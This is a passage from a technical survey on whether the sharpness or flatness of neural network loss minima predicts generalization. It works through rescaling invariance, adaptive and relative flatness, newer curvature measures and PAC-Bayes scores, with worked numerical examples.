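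Computing a Hessian for millions of weights is expensive, so researchers often move the weights $w$ by some disturbance $\delta$ and see how much the loss rises:

$$S_{\max}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w),\qquad S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2 I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]-L(w).$$

Worst-case sharpness, $S_{\max}$, is the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the trained weights. Average-case sharpness, $S_{\text{avg}}$, is the expected rise in loss when every weight receives random noise with standard deviation $\rho$. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) relate both to the Hessian $H$ in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. At a minimum and for small $\rho$, worst-case sharpness is about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$ and average-case sharpness is about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$.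 If training stopped short of a minimum, the slope of the loss dominates worst-case sharpness, making it a poor measure of curvature.

Different definitions of sharpness can rank the same networks differently. Suppose one network has a single direction with curvature 100, another has a hundred directions with curvature 2, and both are flat in all other directions. The second network is 50 times flatter by the top eigenvalue but twice as sharp by the trace.

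### The case for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks in flat regions of the loss surface should overfit less. If a weight can move by 0.1 without affecting the loss, one decimal place is enough to describe it, while a weight whose loss rises steeply on either side may need five. A network that takes fewer bits to describe has less room to store chance details of the training set.

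Another argument starts from the fact that the loss surface on new data differs slightly from the training surface, as if it had been shifted sideways. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss at the old minimum from 0 to 0.5 if the training loss is $50x^2$, but only to 0.005 if it is $0.5x^2$.

Keskar and colleagues published the best-known experimental support for a link between sharpness and generalization in 2016. They measured the highest loss in a small box around the final weights and found that networks trained with large batches reached sharper minima and generalized worse. This suggested that the noise in small-batch SGD steers training away from sharp minima. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which changing the learning rate compensated for the effect of batch size, so batch size may not be the real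 cause.

In 2021 Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method based on sharpness. At each step, SAM searches within a small radius of the current weights for the point where the loss is highest, and lowers the loss there instead of at the current weights. SAM often improves test accuracy, which many researchers took as further evidence that flat minima generalize better.

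### The same function at any sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of sharpness do not describe the function a network computes. They rescaled successive ReLU layers in a way that changes the sharpness but not the network's output.

Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let a network multiply its input by $a$, apply a ReLU and multiply the result by $b$. The only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is the squared error. For positive weights the loss is $(ab-1)^2$, so every pair with $ab=1$ fits perfectly. At those points the Hessian is

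$$H=2\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $2(a^2+b^2)$. The top eigenvalue therefore equals the trace.

| Weights $(a, b)$ | Output for input 1 | Top eigenvalue and trace | Worst rise in loss within radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.021 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 200 | 1.0 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 20,000 | 100 |

All three networks give the same output for every input, yet the sharpness can grow without limit. The ball around (10, 0.1) contains the point (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. In their general proof, Dinh and colleagues likewise shrink one layer until the ball includes the point where that layer's weights are all zero. The loss there is at least as high as that of the best constant prediction.

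Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, the size of the connected region with nearly the same loss, fails in the opposite way. In the example, the strip between the curves $ab=0.9$ and $ab=1.1$ has infinite area, so every minimum is infinitely flat by this definition.

Normalization layers allow a similar rescaling within a single layer. If multiplying the weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged, the multiplication divides the Hessian by $c^2$. The exponential learning-rate schedule of Li and Arora, which made weights 148 times larger in the earlier example, would make the network look about 22,000 times flatter.

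Ordinary training may not end up at such points. Zhang, Reid and colleagues rescaled the layers of a trained MNIST network by a factor of 5.9 and resumed training. The sharpness spiked and quickly decayed, and after a short disturbance the network settled on nearly the same function. They concluded that rescaling had moved the weights to an unnatural region. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, add that the argument of Dinh and colleagues does not hold under weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty on large weights but not the predictions. In the table, the sum of squared weights is 2 in the first row and 10,000 in the last, so weight decay would pull the network back towards (1, 1). The rescaling argument shows that sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes, but leaves open whether sharpness tracks generalization among networks trained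 with the same recipe.

### Repairs that survive rescaling

Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021. It disturbs each weight in proportion to the weight's size, so if a rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its disturbance also becomes ten times larger and the sharpness stays the same. For small radii, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two weights. In the example, all four entries become 2, so the top eigenvalue and the trace are 4 in every row. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness is also unaffected by rescaling in normalization layers and in the attention layers of transformers. The magnitude-aware measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues use a similar idea.

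Relative flatness, due to Petzka and colleagues in the same year, looks at a single layer, usually the last:

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is the row of weights for output $s$ and $H_{s,s'}$ the block of the Hessian for rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. For the weight $b$ in the example, it is $b^2\cdot 2a^2=2$ in every row.

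Shoham and colleagues correct sharpness with a Riemannian metric, which measures the length of a step in weight space by how much it changes the losses on individual examples. The curvature becomes $C^{-1}H$, where $C$ is the average outer product of the per-example gradients. With a single weight, this is the ordinary curvature divided by the average squared gradient. Rescaling the weight multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

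This repair makes the measure invariant to rescaling but leaves open whether flat or sharp minima are better. Shoham and colleagues judge a network by how close its loss on each example is to that of the best network in its class. They show that, with plenty of data, the expected squared difference between these losses shrinks as the Riemannian curvature grows, so sharper minima are better by this criterion.

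### Why confidence looks like flatness

Changes other than rescaling between layers can also alter sharpness without changing any answer. Suppose a two-class classifier has one weight, which equals the score of the correct class on an input of 1. The logistic loss for a score $s$ is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, and its second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class.

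| Score | Probability of the correct class | Curvature $p(1-p)$ | Adaptive curvature $s^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

The classifier makes the same predictions in every row, but the curvature falls by a factor of more than 2,000. Adaptive sharpness also falls, because the exponential decline in $p(1-p)$ eventually outpaces the growth of the squared weight. Training past interpolation keeps raising the scores, so it makes almost any network look flatter.

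Zhang, Reid and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 500 MNIST images. It reached zero training error at epoch 140, and over another 1,000 epochs of training its sharpness kept falling while the function it had learned stayed the same. This drift affected comparisons between networks less, because the correlation between flatness and generalization hardly changed when all the networks trained for longer. A shared stopping rule, such as the loss threshold used by Jiang and colleagues, removes much of the problem.

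Andriushchenko and colleagues used a more direct remedy from Tsuzuku and colleagues, which divides a network's scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. Multiplying all the scores by ten then no longer changes the loss, and the three classifiers in the table become equal.

### Changing the training recipe

The audit by Zhang and Louis covers only some sharpness measures. They measured flatness by perturbing the weights and did not compute the top eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian. The evidence on curvature, and on most of the fixes, comes from other studies.

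Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks than earlier studies used. They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least for good generalization in the flattest networks. Each comparison kept the architecture and training set fixed, which should have made it easier for sharpness to predict generalization.

| Networks | What varied | Finding |
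|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, test errors from 21.8% to 37.2% | Weight decay, augmentation, dropout, learning rate | Correlation near zero or negative; without normalized scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error |
| 72 classifiers based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay, augmentation | No useful ranking on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on sketches and other unusual images |
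| 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | Correlation of at most 0.04, even on a harder test set where errors ran from 45% to 95% |

Neither hypothesis held in any of the three settings. The CLIP result differs from that of Nakai and colleagues, whose sharpness measures kept much of their ranking ability on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Fine-tuning with a high rate led to flatter minima but also destroyed more of the robust features CLIP had learned from a much bigger dataset.

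Some networks in these tests had not reached zero training error, and most were transformers. To rule out both as explanations for the results, Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers. They kept those with at most 1% training error and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was only 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the scores. For transformers without normalization, it was −0.68. Sharpness tracked the learning rate in both architectures, so it is a useful predictor when a higher learning rate helps but misleading when it hurts.

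They also studied diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to show why no single definition works everywhere. With a suitable scaling of the disturbances, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the sizes $|\beta_i|$ of the effective weights, and worst-case sharpness to the largest one. The solution (3, 0, 0, 0) therefore has lower average-case sharpness than (1, 1, 1, 1), with a sum of 3 rather than 4, but higher worst-case sharpness, with a largest entry of 3 rather than 1. Solutions like the first generalize when only a few inputs matter, and solutions like the second when all of them do. Even average-case sharpness, the right definition for sparse data, reached a rank correlation of only about 0.8 with the test loss over 200 such networks.

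The choice of optimizer can also break the correlation between flatness and generalization. Zhang, Reid and colleagues needed networks that fit the same training set but generalize differently, so they added wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Adding more of them made the networks do worse on unseen images. The tasks were sorting MNIST digits into two groups and telling CIFAR-10 cars from cats. With plain SGD, sharper networks generalized worse, though with a lot of scatter. When they trained the fully connected network with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, which has a term that explicitly favours flat regions, test errors stayed similar but the correlation broke down. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, switching to Adam weakened the correlation less.

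Their explanation is based on a function's prior probability, the chance that a network with random weights computes it. This amounts to the volume of weight space that the function occupies. A function with a large volume is flat on average, and in these experiments it also tended to generalize well. But a large region can contain steep patches, and an optimizer may stop in one. To test whether functions with larger volumes are flatter, they used a network with seven binary inputs, small enough that 100 million random draws of the weights gave usable estimates of the prior. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with a higher prior probability were flatter. With Adam and Entropy-SGD, the prior still predicted the test error, but flatness did not.

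### Harder data and stronger regularization

A good measure should rise when harder data raise the test error. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) examined whether sharpness rises only in that case. They trained a small network from 100 random starts to separate two concentric circles of 50 points each. When they randomized some of the labels, sharpness rose and the networks generalized worse, as the flat-minima argument predicts.

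Then they left the labels alone and enlarged the inner circle until its radius was 90% of the outer one's. Every network still classified every test point correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap between the circles narrowed, as measured by both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which is also unaffected by rescaling. A sharp minimum can therefore reflect a tight decision boundary that the data require. Sharpness increased far less than with random labels, especially when measured by relative flatness, so it still contained some information about memorization.

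The measures did worse on real images. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six recipes, using the same ten starting points and data orders for each.

| Recipe | Test accuracy | Generalization gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.065 | 60 |
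| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Both measures rank the six recipes exactly backwards. The sharper networks also did better on corrupted images. Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is, and see no level of sharpness that is ideal across tasks. They add that sharpness alone does not improve a network.

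Differences in confidence may explain part of the pattern. Training accuracy, which is the test accuracy plus the gap, is 100% in the first four rows, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM. A network that sees a new variant of each picture in every epoch has less chance to become extremely confident in its answers, and lower confidence can increase curvature. In the one-weight classifier above, a drop in the score from 10 to 5 raises even the adaptive curvature 37-fold. Comparing networks with equal training loss would be cleaner. Even if confidence explains part of the pattern, sharpness is still a poor practical guide here, because anyone who chose the flattest of these recipes would have picked the worst one.

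The SAM rows are also evidence against the argument that SAM works by finding flat minima. SAM lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood, which need not lower the curvature by other definitions. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalization in some settings. In others, some of the flattest possible networks generalize badly. In some of those cases, sharpness-minimizing algorithms still find networks that generalize well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

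### Is flatness necessary for generalization?

A measure that fails to rank networks can still identify a condition necessary for generalizing well. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) make this weaker claim about relative flatness in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They tested it with grokking, which makes memorization and generalization easy to tell apart.

Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, for a million steps. The relative flatness measure stayed high throughout memorization and dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. Neural collapse, a rival candidate in which a network's internal representations bunch into one tight cluster per class, began to appear earlier, while the network was still memorizing. When they suppressed the clustering in a network trained on CIFAR-10,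 its accuracy did not drop.

The more important experiment changed flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the loss. Relative flatness is larger for sharper solutions, so this rewarded sharpness. Validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60%, against 78% for the best ordinary run, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it reached about 38% instead of 43%. When the term was removed partway through training, accuracy recovered, and relative flatness on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9 over the same period.

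This is better evidence than a correlation, but other explanations are possible. Han and colleagues applied standard regularization after removing the term, which helped the recovery. They also report that the term works only while the network is uncertain, so it conflicts with the cross-entropy loss. Pushing a network towards sharpness may therefore harm it by preventing it from fitting the data confidently. Their wording varies between "necessary" and "potentially necessary", and they note that encouraging flatness does not improve generalization much. The ResNet-18 results of Mason-Williams and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the claim, since their best network had a relative flatness of 4,971. But the two groups computed the quantity differently, so the raw numbers may not be on the same scale.

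Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in what Han and colleagues had actually optimized. The exact relative flatness of the last layer takes some effort to compute, so they used an upper bound. For one example with internal features $h$, class probabilities $p$ and last-layer weights $W$, the two quantities are

$$\kappa=\|h\|^2\operatorname{Tr}\big(W^\top P\,W\big)\quad\text{and}\quad B=\|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big),$$

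where $P=\operatorname{Diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Each class has its own row of weights in $W$. The probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores, so adding the same vector to every row changes no prediction. It does not change $\kappa$ either, but it does change $B$.

A classifier with two classes, one feature equal to 1, and weights of 1 and −1 has a score difference of 2 and gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Both $\kappa$ and $B$ equal 0.42. Adding 1 to each weight gives 2 and 0. The predictions and $\kappa$ stay the same, but $B$ doubles to 0.84. Adding 100 instead would raise $B$ to 4,200. Such classifiers are often written with one class's weights set to zero, which makes that class the reference. Opazo proves that the average of $B$ over all choices of reference class is exactly twice its value for the centred version, in which the rows average to zero.

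In ordinary training the discrepancy is modest. In five ResNets that Opazo trained without any artificial shift, $B$ started 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay brought it closer over time. The discrepancy becomes a problem when $B$ is part of the training objective, because training can then raise $B$ by adding a common vector to all the rows, which increases the apparent sharpness without changing the function. Opazo also shifted the rows of 45 trained models until $B$ was 100 times larger, a deliberately extreme factor, then gave the original and shifted versions one identical training step that included $B$. Every pair diverged, and in the five fully trained ResNets some predicted probabilities changed by 0.99 or more. With the centred version of $B$, the pairs matched almost to machine precision.

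Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced the central effect. The penalized networks were 10.6 points behind on average and recovered strongly once the penalty was removed. The delay that resembles grokking was less reliable. Three of the five runs memorized the training set without falling far enough behind, and the other two fell behind without memorizing it. On modular addition, no run showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, although three had not begun to generalize when the experiment ended. In a separate test, Opazo held $B$ at about 100 times its normal value by shifting only the rows, and grokking began at exactly the same step as before. The value of $B$ alone therefore cannot determine when a network generalizes. These results do not show that flatness is unnecessary, and the experiment meant to test whether the exact relative flatness must fall before a network generalizes was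 inconclusive.

### Newer measures

Instead of adding up the curvatures, Shoham and colleagues count the directions in which the loss is noticeably curved. Their soft rank is

$$\operatorname{rank}_\lambda(H)=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda},$$

where the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is far above $\lambda$ and as almost 0 if it is far below. With $\lambda=0.01$, the two-weight network has a soft rank of 0.9975 at (1, 1) and 0.99995 at (10, 0.1), although the top eigenvalue rises fiftyfold.

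A network is calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. In theory, the expected gap in the loss for a calibrated network is the soft rank divided by the number of training examples, given plenty of data and some further assumptions. Shoham and colleagues trained small networks of up to three layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 5,000 to 20,000 examples and a range of learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay coefficients. The soft rank, calculated from the training data, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the top eigenvalue.

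Soft rank has been tested across different amounts of data and changes to several parts of the training recipe, but every network trained with Adam for the same 200,000 steps. The correlation was also computed over all the networks together, so it could partly reflect differences between datasets, much as pooling raised the score of the depth measure of Jiang and colleagues. Shoham and colleagues found that soft rank becomes less predictive as networks overfit. Confidence could again explain this, because an overfitted network is nearly certain about its training examples, which flattens the loss there, but makes confident mistakes on new ones.

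Rényi sharpness uses only the shape of the spectrum. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace, which turns the eigenvalues into shares that add up to 1. They then compute the Rényi entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and reverse its sign:

$$-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log\sum_i\left(\frac{h_i}{\operatorname{tr}(H)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

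The order $\alpha$ sets how much weight the largest shares get. With $\alpha=0.5$, two equal eigenvalues give −0.69 and a 95:5 split gives −0.36, so the uneven spectrum counts as sharper. Multiplying a layer's Hessian by a constant doesn't change the measure, so rescaling between layers doesn't affect it. Confidence wouldn't affect it either if it shrank all the curvatures equally.

Zhang, Sun and Liu varied the learning rate, optimizer and weight decay for ResNets on three image datasets and for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the trace, the norm of the weights, and newer measures such as adaptive sharpness. However, they reported results for the value of $\alpha$ that gave the highest correlation in each layer, and a measure with an adjustable parameter can more easily fit any given set of networks. Their rule for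 choosing $\alpha$ from the shape of the spectrum did agree with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Each comparison used one architecture and one training set, so it is unknown whether Rényi sharpness falls at the right rate as the training set grows.

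## PAC-Bayes measures computed from the trained weights

Average-case sharpness, the expected rise in loss when random noise is added to the weights, also appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a random collection of networks. If the collection consists of one trained network with noise added to its weights, the bound combines the amount of noise the network tolerates with the size of its weights. Jiang and colleagues turned this bound into a family of scores. Zhang and Louis tested one of them, the "origin" score, more closely because it was considered one of the best of its kind.

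### The theorem

The theorem involves two probability distributions over networks. The prior $P$ must not depend on the training data. The posterior $Q$ may depend on them in any way. To classify an example, one draws a network from $Q$ and takes its answer. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, for every $Q$ at once:

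$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{true error}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training error}]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over networks $w$ drawn from $Q$, of $\ln\big(Q(w)/P(w)\big)$. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks that were improbable under $P$. Suppose the prior $P$ gives 1,000 networks equal probability and the posterior $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them. The KL divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the square-root term in the bound is 3.1 percentage points. If $Q$ instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 of the networks, the divergence falls to $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and the square-root term falls to 2.7 points.

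The proof is short. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a network's true error exceeds its training error, or zero if it does not. For any fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality makes large values of $\Delta$ so rare that $e^{2(n-1)\Delta^2}$ averages at most $n$ over all training sets. Since the prior does not depend on the training set, this also holds for the average over networks drawn from $P$. A positive quantity with an average of at most $n$ exceeds $n/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so for all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets the prior average is below $n/\delta$. To move from the prior to the posterior, the proof uses an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the network:

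$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{f}\big].$$

Setting $f=2(n-1)\Delta^2$ gives $2(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta^2]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so dividing by $2(n-1)$ and taking the square root gives the theorem.

### From the theorem to a score

Jiang and colleagues take as the posterior the trained weights $w$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight. Their prior has the same spread but is centred on zero, so the KL divergence between the two is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A larger $\sigma$ lowers the divergence but makes the network less accurate, which raises the first term of the bound. They therefore use the largest $\sigma$ at which the noisy network still gets at most 10% of the training examples wrong. They find it by binary search between a preset floor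 and ceiling, measuring accuracy at each step over many random draws of the noise.

This procedure breaks a rule of the theorem, because $\sigma$ also sets the width of the prior and so must not depend on the data. They repair it by restricting $\sigma$ to fewer than 20,000 preset values and requiring the theorem to hold for all of them at once, which adds $\ln 20{,}000$, or about 10. The noisy training error is about 10% for every network, so only the second term of the bound distinguishes them. In the notation of Zhang and Louis, the origin score is

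$$C_{\text{orig}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+10}.$$

As an example, a network has a weight vector of length 50, tolerates noise of $\sigma=0.05$, and was trained on 10,000 examples, with $\delta=0.01$. The first term under the root is 2,500/0.01 = 250,000, and the other two add only 24. The root is about 500, and dividing by $\sqrt n=100$ gives a score of 5.0. The resulting bound on the error is 510%, which is vacuous. In practice the score is $\|w\|/(2\sigma\sqrt n)$. This network's weight vector is 1,000 times as long as $\sigma$, and the ratio would have to be below about 180 for the bound to be non-vacuous.

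By the same formula, the KL divergence per training example is about twice the square of the score, or 50 in this case.

The initialization score replaces $\|w\|$ with the distance the weights moved from their random starting values. The theorem allows this because those values do not depend on the data. Another variant drops the weights and keeps only the tolerated noise. Jiang and colleagues found that it ranked networks almost as well as the full origin score, with a Ψ of about 0.35 compared with 0.36. The tolerated noise therefore accounts for nearly all of the origin score's success in their rankings.

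The magnitude-aware scores use noise proportional to each weight's size, with a factor $\sigma'$, and a prior with one common width. If all weights have the same size, each adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/\sigma'^2)$ to the KL divergence. With a million weights, 10,000 examples and a tolerated noise of 50% ($\sigma' = 0.5$), the score is about 6.3. Halving the tolerated noise would raise this score by a third, to 8.4, but would double the origin score.

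The magnitude-aware score comes close to counting weights, because the noise enters through a logarithm while the number of weights enters as a factor. In Jiang and colleagues' results, its ψ was −0.907 when only depth varied, so it ranked nearly every comparison backwards, as the parameter count did. Its overall Ψ was −0.126. (The magnitude-aware sharpness measures that ranked networks so well use only the tolerated noise and leave out this sum.) Among networks of equal test error, the magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure typically varied by 9%, but this near-perfect stability is less impressive than it looks because the count of weights does not vary at all.

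### Easy and hard data get the same score

Jiang and colleagues ranked networks trained on one dataset of fixed size, so they could not test whether a score changes with the dataset or its size. Zhang and Louis tested this by training ResNet-50 with the same settings on growing samples of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error differed clearly between the datasets. It was lowest and fell fastest on MNIST, and it was highest and fell slowest on CIFAR-10. The origin score had nearly the same value and slope on all three, so it would wrongly suggest that the datasets are about equally hard and that more data would help about equally on each.

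In their label-noise experiment, with 10,000 training images, the score's behaviour depended on the training recipe:

| Recipe | Origin score as the share of wrong labels grows |
|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | rises steadily from about 3.6 to above 4.7 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | shallow U-shape around 8 |
| SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | plateau at about 12 to 13 |

Only the first recipe gives the right trend, and its score rises by only about 30%. Switching from Adam to SGD at the same learning rate roughly triples the score. A network trained with SGD on correct labels therefore scores more than twice as high as one trained with Adam on heavily corrupted labels. The initialization score grows strongly with the noise under Adam but only mildly under SGD.

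In another experiment, they destroyed the information in the images instead of the labels. They trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, either intact or with their pixels in random order, using independent random orders for training and test images. The table shows the runs in which they kept the network with the best cross-entropy loss.

| Network and optimizer | Test error, intact | Score, intact | Test error, shuffled | Score, shuffled |
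|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 3.3% | 1.53 | 49.7% | 2.23 |
| Fully connected, Adam | 3.4% | 1.21 | 49.2% | 1.79 |
| ResNet-50, SGD | 2.2% | 15.4 | 46.0% | 13.8 |
| ResNet-50, Adam | 1.6% | 4.5 | 43.7% | 4.2 |

The score rose by almost half for the fully connected network. This is the right direction, but a small increase given that accuracy dropped from near-perfect to chance level. For ResNet-50, the score fell. It also fell in both runs where the researchers instead kept the network with the best accuracy, so the wrong trend appears under all four recipes.

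The formula explains much of this. At a fixed number of examples, the data can affect the origin score only through the ratio $\|w\|/\sigma$. The length of the weight vector, $\|w\|$, depends heavily on the starting values, the optimizer, the weight decay and the length of training. The tolerated noise, $\sigma$, depends partly on the data, but every weight receives noise of the same size. In a fifty-layer network, how fast these random errors grow from layer to layer probably depends more on the architecture and the scale of the weights than on what the network has learned. That would fit the table, where the score responds correctly for the shallower network but not for the deep one.

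The slopes come from the formula, which divides by $\sqrt n$, like that of the path norm. If $\|w\|/\sigma$ changes little as the training set grows, the score falls at nearly the same rate on any dataset, however quickly the test error falls. Zhang and Louis found nearly straight learning curves for the whole PAC-Bayes family with SGD on Fashion-MNIST, which fits this explanation. With Adam the curves bent, so the ratio must have changed with $n$. Raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 swapped the order of the origin and magnitude-aware scores at the end of the curve.

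This does not contradict the theorem, because a 500% bound on the error holds for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a bound too large to serve as a guarantee is useful only if it tracks the error, and this one does not do so across datasets.

### Drift after interpolation

Zhang and Louis also tracked the scores during the long ResNet-50 runs on Fashion-MNIST. The origin and initialization scores kept growing slowly after interpolation under Adam but stayed flat within the error bars under SGD.

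The weight norm followed the same pattern in those runs, but a larger norm alone does not raise the origin score. The score rises only if the norm grows by a larger factor than the noise the weights can tolerate, and it is not obvious why that would happen. Most of ResNet-50's weights feed into normalization layers, so multiplying those weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged and lets them tolerate ten times as much noise.

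A possible explanation is that the score uses a single $\sigma$ for the whole network. The final layer, which computes the logits, has no normalization after it. If the earlier layers grow and the final layer does not, the final layer can still withstand only as much noise as before. This limits $\sigma$ for all the weights, so the score rises with the norm of the earlier layers.

### What rescaling the weights should do

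The exponential learning-rate schedule is a cleaner test because it enlarges the weights of a scale-invariant network without changing the function the network computes. The PAC-Bayes scores still rose steeply in an MNIST experiment by Zhang and Louis. Zhang and Louis named the origin score as the main example. The scores should not rise in a fully scale-invariant network, so this result, which at first looks like the strongest evidence against them, may be weaker than it seems.

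Suppose we multiply both the weights and the noise by a factor $c$. The noisy weights are then $cw+cu=c\,(w+u)$, where $u$ is the original noise. The network computes the same function with these weights as with $w+u$, so its training error is unchanged. The largest tolerable noise has therefore also grown by a factor of $c$, and $\|w\|/\sigma$ is unchanged. In the earlier example, a weight vector of length 500 would go with a tolerated noise of 0.5, and the score would still be 5.0.

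The search for $\sigma$ may explain why the score grows so large. The procedure of Jiang and colleagues only tries values up to a preset ceiling. If the weights grow a millionfold, the tolerable noise may lie far above that ceiling, and the search then returns the ceiling. Once $\sigma$ stays at the ceiling, the score grows in proportion to the weights. Zhang and Louis do not report how they searched for $\sigma$ in this experiment.

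The output layer is another possible explanation. Their network's final layer was frozen, so the network was scale-invariant only in the weights that training changed. If the noise also reaches the frozen layer, that layer limits $\sigma$. If, for example, it can withstand noise of at most 0.2, and the other weights grow 148-fold as in the earlier weight decay calculation, the length grows from 50 to 7,400 and the score rises from 5 to 185. Zhang and Louis do not state whether the frozen layer received noise. If it did not, and the search had no upper limit, the origin score should have stayed constant.

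Neither explanation works for the magnitude-aware scores. Their noise is relative to each weight, so the tolerated factor $\sigma'$ stays the same however much the hidden weights grow, and a frozen layer adds only a logarithmic term. Zhang and Louis included these variants in the experiment and described the rise for the family as a whole. If a magnitude-aware score rose by many orders of magnitude, that would suggest a problem with the calculation rather than with the idea behind the score.

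In a network without normalization, rescaling two successive ReLU layers in opposite directions raises the origin score, even if the search for $\sigma$ is perfect. If one layer grows tenfold and the next shrinks tenfold, $\|w\|/\sigma$ rises because the shrunken layer tolerates only about a tenth of the noise and the weight vector is longer. Scaling up the weights of a scale-invariant network also changes the initialization score, but only up to a limit. Once the weights are very large, their starting values no longer matter, and the score approaches the origin score.

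Jiang and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their large comparison by removing each normalization layer before computing any measure, folding its rescaling into the weights in front of it. The folded weights do not depend on the original scale, so the exponential schedule would not change them. The blow-up therefore shows the risk of computing a score on raw weights. It is a much weaker argument against PAC-Bayes scores than their failure to distinguish MNIST from CIFAR-10, which rescaling cannot fix.

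### Certificates that optimize the noise

All these scores use the same crude posterior, isotropic noise around the weights that SGD or Adam reached. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior, so one can instead search for the posterior that gives the smallest bound.

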